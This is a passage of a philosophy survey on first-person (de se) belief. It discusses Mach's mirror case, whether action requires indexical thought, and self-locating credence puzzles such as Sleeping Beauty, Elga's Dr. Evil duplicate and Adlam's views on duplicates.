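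They don't claim that people really work like this, since a single possible exception would refute the view that action must involve first-person beliefs. So they imagine a god who acts by thought alone. When he wants a beer on the table, he intends that there be one, and it appears. He doesn't need to know where he is or how to move, so it is hard to see why he would need to think "I". They also imagine gods who carry out people's intentions for them. A helpful god sends François under the table as soon as François believes that François is in danger. A less helpful god waits until François also believes "I am François".

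A difference in ability explains why Mach and the passenger act differently, but not why Mach's own behaviour changes when he recognises himself, since he could have straightened his coat before then. Cappelen and Dever can reply that this is an ordinary Frege puzzle, because Mach thought of the man only as "that man". But suppose again that Mach has forgotten his name. He hears that Mach's coat is crooked, wants Mach to look tidy, and is able to straighten the coat. He would still sit there, because people seem not to act on such beliefs and desires until they realise that they are the person concerned.

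Torre replies with a version of the burning trousers example. David's trousers are on fire, and Susan sees it. Both want David to put the fire out, and both believe that he will if he stops, drops and rolls. Unknown to Susan, a wireless link connects her brain to the part of David's brain that controls his movements, so she too could make him drop and roll. She has the ability and the right beliefs and desires, but she doesn't do it. Torre compares her to someone waiting outside a locked classroom, unaware that the key is in his pocket. He concludes that to act, people also need beliefs about what they themselves can do.

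Susan's case shows that ability isn't enough, but Torre's conclusion seems too strong. McKay observes that someone who sees a cookie and wants it usually just picks it up, without any further belief that they can. He thinks a belief is an "I" belief partly because it is directly connected with such abilities. If he is right, David needs only the belief "My trousers are on fire", and Cappelen and Dever are wrong to treat ability and belief as rival explanations.

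In *De Se Attitudes and Action*, Ninan (2019) sets aside whether every action needs an "I" belief. He applies his argument about agreement and action to how we predict what people will do. Suppose a bear is chasing Al while Betty looks on. Al believes "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", and he wants it to leave, so we expect him to roll up. But if what Al believes is an ordinary proposition, Betty can share both his belief and his desire. We should then expect her to roll up too, which would be bizarre.

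Whether Betty thinks of Al as "you", "Al" or "the man in the red hat", she has no reason to roll up. Ninan contrasts her with Diane, who wants to visit Mark Twain's grave and believes that Samuel Clemens is buried in Elmira. If Diane doesn't go to Elmira, we can say that she doesn't yet share the belief of someone who thinks "Mark Twain is buried in Elmira", and that she would go if she did. We can't defend the prediction about Betty in this way, so Ninan thinks that her case raises a problem peculiar to first-person belief.

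Cappelen and Dever could answer that Al's belief gives both people a reason for Al to roll up, and that only Al can do that. But they would then have to predict people's actions from their abilities as well as their beliefs and desires, and Susan would be a counterexample.

Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, sets aside the case of gods and argues only about the kinds of action that people commonly perform. To pick up a cup, a person must be sensitive to where the cup is in relation to himself. Prosser imagines a creature that lives on a line and shoots out its tongue whenever food is one metre away. To tell whether food is at that distance, anyone else would normally have to find out where the creature and the food are and compare their positions. The creature only has to register how far away the food is. It needn't represent itself, so Prosser calls its information "first-person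 redundant".

He then argues that people couldn't act without information of this kind. Suppose Mach knows only that the crooked lapel is to Mach's left. He is no better placed than a passenger who knows the same thing and has to get Mach to move. Mach would need to know how he himself is related to Mach, and knowing this only as a fact about how Mach is related to Mach wouldn't help. To act, he needs some information in the form "to the left", which doesn't have to specify whose left.

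Prosser also wonders whether the god is a real exception, since he has to form an intention deliberately and may need some awareness of his own power to carry it out. Cappelen and Dever have a good answer, a demigod who can produce beer by intending it, but not biscuits, and who doesn't keep track of her limits. She just intends things, and sometimes they happen. So perhaps some possible being could act without anything like an "I" belief, but that doesn't help explain how Mach could straighten his coat.

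### A private name for oneself

Prosser thinks that the states people need for action are not themselves indexical, as Ruth Millikan had already argued in 1990. In the revised version of her paper *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, she points out that we have to use context to work out what an indexical refers to. If a postcard reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome", we need to know who wrote it. Mach doesn't have to interpret his own thoughts like this, by finding an "I" in his head and checking whose head it is.

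Millikan therefore suggests that a private name could replace "I" in thought. She writes hers "@RM", and it refers to her in every context. It differs from her ordinary name because she knows how to directly move the person it names. Mach could have a private name too, such as "@EM". He might think "That man is shabby", or even "Mach is shabby", without touching his coat, but if he thought "@EM is shabby", he would reach for it.

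She then doubts that people need even a name for themselves. Someone who thinks "And now to bed" doesn't mention himself. A honey bee's dance shows other bees the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun, although no part of the dance stands for the hive or the sun. In the same way, Mach could see that a seat was in front of him without representing himself.

If Millikan is right, people don't need an inner word that works like the English "I". But Mach still changes when he recognises himself, and her account of the change is close to Perry's. Mach's private name for himself, "@EM", is special only because it is connected with what he can do, and Perry defines a self-notion partly by such connections. The private names alone can't explain why all the messy shoppers look in their own carts, since each shopper has a different one. But each name is connected in the same way with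 its owner's actions.

Perry now says that he never believed in mental indexicals. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), he explains that by "essential" he meant essential for conveying something to a hearer. For example, Jane tells her office-mate Fred that a meeting starts at noon, then looks at her watch and dashes off, saying that it starts now. Only "now" explains to Fred why she is in a hurry. A year later, Perry added that a newborn baby who sees a nipple and sucks it doesn't need an indexical to do this.

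Perry's critics had some excuse, because in 1979 he wrote that beliefs about who and where one is, and what time it is, "seem essentially indexical". But even then he used sentences containing "I" to classify people's belief states, without claiming that people had such sentences in their heads. On this reading, Perry and Millikan disagree mainly about whether to call Mach's idea of himself a notion or a name.

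## How does the case bear on probabilities about who and where one is?

Under the overhead mirror, Mach might think it fairly likely, but not certain, that he is the shabby man. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. They usually treat someone whose credence in rain is 0.3 as dividing 0.3 among the possible worlds where it rains and 0.7 among the rest. On Lewis's account of belief, we instead divide credence among centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a person and a time marked in them. Mach's credence that he is shabby is then the total he gives to centred worlds in which the marked person is shabby.

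Lewis asked in 1979 what this would change in decision theory, which explains people's choices by their credences and how much they want each outcome. He answered "very little", because the calculations stay the same. Suppose brushing his coat takes Mach one unit of effort, and would do him five units of good if he is the shabby man and none if he isn't. He should brush it if his credence in being the shabby man is above 1/5, just as he should take an umbrella if rain is likely enough.

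### Lifting a hat

Mach can find out who he is by experiment. Suppose that he starts with a credence of 1/2 in being the shabby man, and that another passenger's head hides the smart figure in the mirror. Mach lifts his hat, and the shabby figure does the same. If Mach is the shabby man, this was bound to happen. If the shabby man is someone else, he would have lifted his hat at that moment only by chance, say one time in ten. The ordinary rule for updating on evidence, conditionalization, is to drop the possibilities that the evidence rules out and rescale the others so that they add up to 1. Mach's new credence is

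(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/10) = 10/11,

or about 0.91. If he lifts his hat again and the figure copies him again, it rises to 100/101.

The calculation works only because Mach can't see the smart figure. If he could see both men and only the shabby one lifted his hat, he would know he was the shabby one. If both did, he would learn nothing about which man he was, since whichever he was, the other must have happened to lift his hat too.

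We also had to choose the starting credence of 1/2, since nothing in Mach's footnote determines it. Having two candidates suggests 1/2, but Mach may remember how he usually dresses. If he thinks of himself as a smartly dressed man and starts at 1/10, the first lift raises his credence only to 10/19, just over 1/2. On the real omnibus, it had probably not crossed his mind that he might be the man he saw. If we give him a starting credence of 1/1000, he needs three lifts to reach about 1/2, and if we give him 0, his credence stays at 0 however many lifts he sees.

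### "It is not yet noon"

Conditionalization can give the wrong result when a belief is true now and false later. At half past eleven, a professor with a meeting at noon is certain that it is not yet noon. Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, because it only rescales the credences of the remaining possibilities and can't restore one that has been ruled out. So a professor who followed the rule would still be certain at noon that it was not yet noon, and would miss the meeting.

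The professor made no mistake at half past eleven. The rule suits beliefs like "the atomic number of lead is 82", which don't become false as the day goes on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Namjoong Kim showed that Richard Jeffrey's rule, which also allows for uncertain evidence, fails just as badly. Lewis later acknowledged in a footnote that his "very little" had been too quick.

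Kim's remedy is to set Thursday's credence that it rained yesterday equal to Wednesday's credence that it is raining today. Others carry forward only beliefs whose truth doesn't change over time, such as the belief that it rains on Wednesday, and work out the rest from those. Schwarz reports in *Dynamic rationality* that he and Christopher Meacham arrived at the same replacement rule. He showed that people who follow it maximise the expected accuracy of their credences, but he doesn't think he and Meacham have convinced anyone that it is correct.

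### Sleeping Beauty

So far, the uncertainty has been about the time or about which man one is. Elga's (2000) *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* drew philosophers' attention to a case in which such uncertainty seems to affect one's credence in an ordinary fact. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

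Elga's answer is 1/3:

1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails. It would be either Monday or Tuesday, and the two wakings feel exactly alike, so she should give them equal credence. "Tails and Monday" is therefore as likely as "tails and Tuesday".
2. The researchers could just as well toss the coin after Monday's waking. Suppose they do, and Beauty learns that it is Monday. Her credence that a fair coin will land heads should be 1/2. "Heads and Monday" is therefore as likely as "tails and Monday".
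3. The three possibilities are equally likely and add up to 1, so each gets 1/3. The coin landed heads in only one of them.

Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2:

1. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2.
2. Only new evidence that bears on the toss could justify changing it. When she wakes, she learns nothing of the kind, because she knew that she would wake at least once however the coin landed.
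3. Her credence in heads is therefore still 1/2, and the two tails wakings get 1/4 each.

They agree that the two tails wakings are equally likely, but disagree about what Beauty should think if she learns that it is Monday. On Lewis's numbers, her credence in heads rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4), or 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. This is hard to believe about a fair coin, but Lewis accepted it, and argued that learning that it is Monday gives her a kind of evidence about the future that people don't normally have.

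Elga has to accept something odd too. On Sunday, Beauty knows that her credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday, although by then she will have learned nothing that rules out a possible world, and the researchers won't yet have given her the drug. Elga explains that on Sunday the time has no bearing on how the coin lands. When she wakes, her credence in heads is 1/2 assuming it is Monday and 0 assuming it is Tuesday, so her overall credence is an average of the two.

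In *Credence and self-location*, Peter J. Lewis (2010) describes the principles that each answer conflicts with. "Thirders" have to give up or modify conditionalization and Reflection, the principle that people should already have the credence they know they will rationally come to have. "Halfers" have to give up or modify the Principal Principle, that credences should match known chances. Some philosophers, called double halfers, keep Beauty's credence at 1/2 before and after she learns that it is Monday, but they too have to depart from ordinary conditionalization.

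Betting seems to favour 1/3. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can pay $20 for a ticket worth $50 if the coin landed heads. A halfer values the ticket at $25 and buys it, while a thirder values it at about $17 and doesn't. If the coin lands heads, the halfer gains $30, but if it lands tails, she buys two tickets and loses $40, so on average she loses $5. Conitzer (2015) proves in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that thirders do best whenever the winnings from different wakings add up, provided that they judge each choice by what it causes. But he also describes a game with three wakings and no coin in which someone with the right credences can reason her way to $100 when she could have had $200, so a poor payoff needn't mean that her credences were wrong.

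### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga defends the principle that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people marked in them can't tell their situations apart. In his example, Dr. Evil is on his moon base when he reads that someone has made a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the base. The duplicate will be tortured unless he surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should give equal credence to being himself and to being the duplicate, and so should take the threat seriously.

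The principle doesn't cover situations in different possible worlds. Elga calls a version that covered them "absurd", because it would require people to consider themselves as likely as not to be brains in vats. The principle by itself also doesn't give each of Beauty's three wakings a probability of 1/3, because the heads waking is in a different world from the two tails wakings. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) notes this while defending the 1/3 answer.

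Elga argues for the principle with a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al in his sleep and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Both men wake in indistinguishable states. Five minutes later, the researchers put one of them into a coma: the duplicate if the coin landed heads, Al if it landed tails. Let *a* be Al's credence that he is Al when he first wakes. If he is still awake after the five minutes, conditionalization gives him a credence in heads of

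0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

Elga thinks that it should still be 0.1, because Al has learned nothing relevant to the coin. The formula gives 0.1 only if *a* is 1/2, so Al should have divided his credence equally.

The weak point is Elga's premise that Al has learned nothing relevant. If he had thought he was more likely to be Al than the duplicate, he would count staying awake as evidence for heads. The premise therefore comes close to assuming that he shouldn't think either identity more likely.

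### What Mach can do that Dr. Evil can't

Mach can find out which passenger he is by lifting his hat or looking down at his coat, but lifting a hat doesn't tell Dr. Evil whether he is the duplicate, because the other man lifts an identical hat at the same moment. To put Mach in Dr. Evil's position, we would have to replace the two passengers with duplicates who had the same thoughts and always moved together. Mach's story also has nothing like Beauty's coin, whose result determines how many times she wakes.

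All these people are asking the same kind of question, though: "Which one am I?" or "Which time is this?" Anthropic reasoning, in which people draw conclusions about the world from their own place among its observers, depends on beliefs that answer such questions. Elga's seminar *Decision Theory* (2025) began with Lewis on *de se* belief and went on to arguments about multiple universes. Mach's case is a reason to take *de se* beliefs seriously, but it favors neither thirders nor halfers, because both can describe his mistake in the same way.

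Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, draws a distinction that shows how much Mach's case differs from Dr. Evil's. Uncertainty is purely self-locating if all the centred worlds in question belong to one possible world, and superficially self-locating if they belong to different ones. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has the superficial kind, because in each possible world they woke at just one time that morning.

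Adlam argues that pure uncertainty requires people whose experiences are exactly alike. Suppose two copies of a woman wake with their hair dyed, one blue and one green, and only one of the dyes makes the eyes sting. The copy with sore eyes can ask what colour hair the copy with sore eyes has, and the two answers describe different possible worlds. Mach can likewise ask whether the man who is wondering has the shabby coat. A detective who had never met him could assign a credence to that based on what Mach owned and how he had spent the night. Mach's uncertainty is therefore superficial, even though we earlier represented it with a single world for simplicity.

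### Can anyone be wrong about which duplicate they are?

Adlam holds that, under pure uncertainty, reason requires only that credences obey the laws of probability. *Questioning Self-Location* gives the example of seven duplicates, each with hair a different colour of the rainbow, who haven't yet looked in a mirror. If they bet on their hair colour and want to maximise their total winnings, they should bet as if each colour were equally likely. But if the red-haired one will die before she can spend anything, they may prefer to bet as if none of them had red hair. Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, such credences only record how much each duplicate's winnings matter to the person betting, which reason doesn't dictate.

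Adlam argues that we can't settle credences by saying they should aim at truth, whatever anyone cares about, because we would first have to say whose beliefs should be true, and that choice already fixes the credences. Adlam also rejects equal credence in each duplicate as a basic principle of reason. We give each face of a die 1/6, rather than 1/2 to "one" and 1/2 to "not one", because of how people throw dice, and no similar process puts a person into one duplicate or another. Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, extend the point to the theory that every outcome of a quantum measurement happens in some branch of the universe. They argue that if 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, 43% is only a proportion until someone picks a marble.

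Adlam's view is hard to accept when nearly all the duplicates are alike. If a thousand duplicates all have blue hair and know it, each can be certain that her own hair is blue. If one of them has green hair instead, surely each should still be almost certain that hers is blue. Adlam considers a similar argument about simulated people, and replies that certainty of not being simulated may rest on the belief that simulated people can't have experiences like one's own. A single simulated copy would prove that belief false, so certainty need not give way to near-certainty. This reply doesn't apply to hair, since the duplicates were certain only because they knew that everyone's hair was blue, not because they thought blue hair felt special.

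People who use the freedom that Adlam allows also face problems with chance. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026) examines views on which people should favour some positions over others. Such views help to resist scepticism, but they lead to puzzles about deferring to known chances and about Reflection. Suppose, for example, that Al is 90% confident that he is Al when he wakes. If he is still awake five minutes later, the formula gives him a credence in heads of 1/2, although he knows that the coin had only a 10% chance of landing heads.

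Adlam can say that Al's credence should be 10%. Once only one man is awake, the uncertainty is superficial, and Adlam denies that Al's new credence has to match what he would have calculated beforehand. This answer keeps Al's credence in line with the chance, but it requires giving up ordinary conditionalization in a case where, unlike the professor's, the passing of time doesn't cause the problem.
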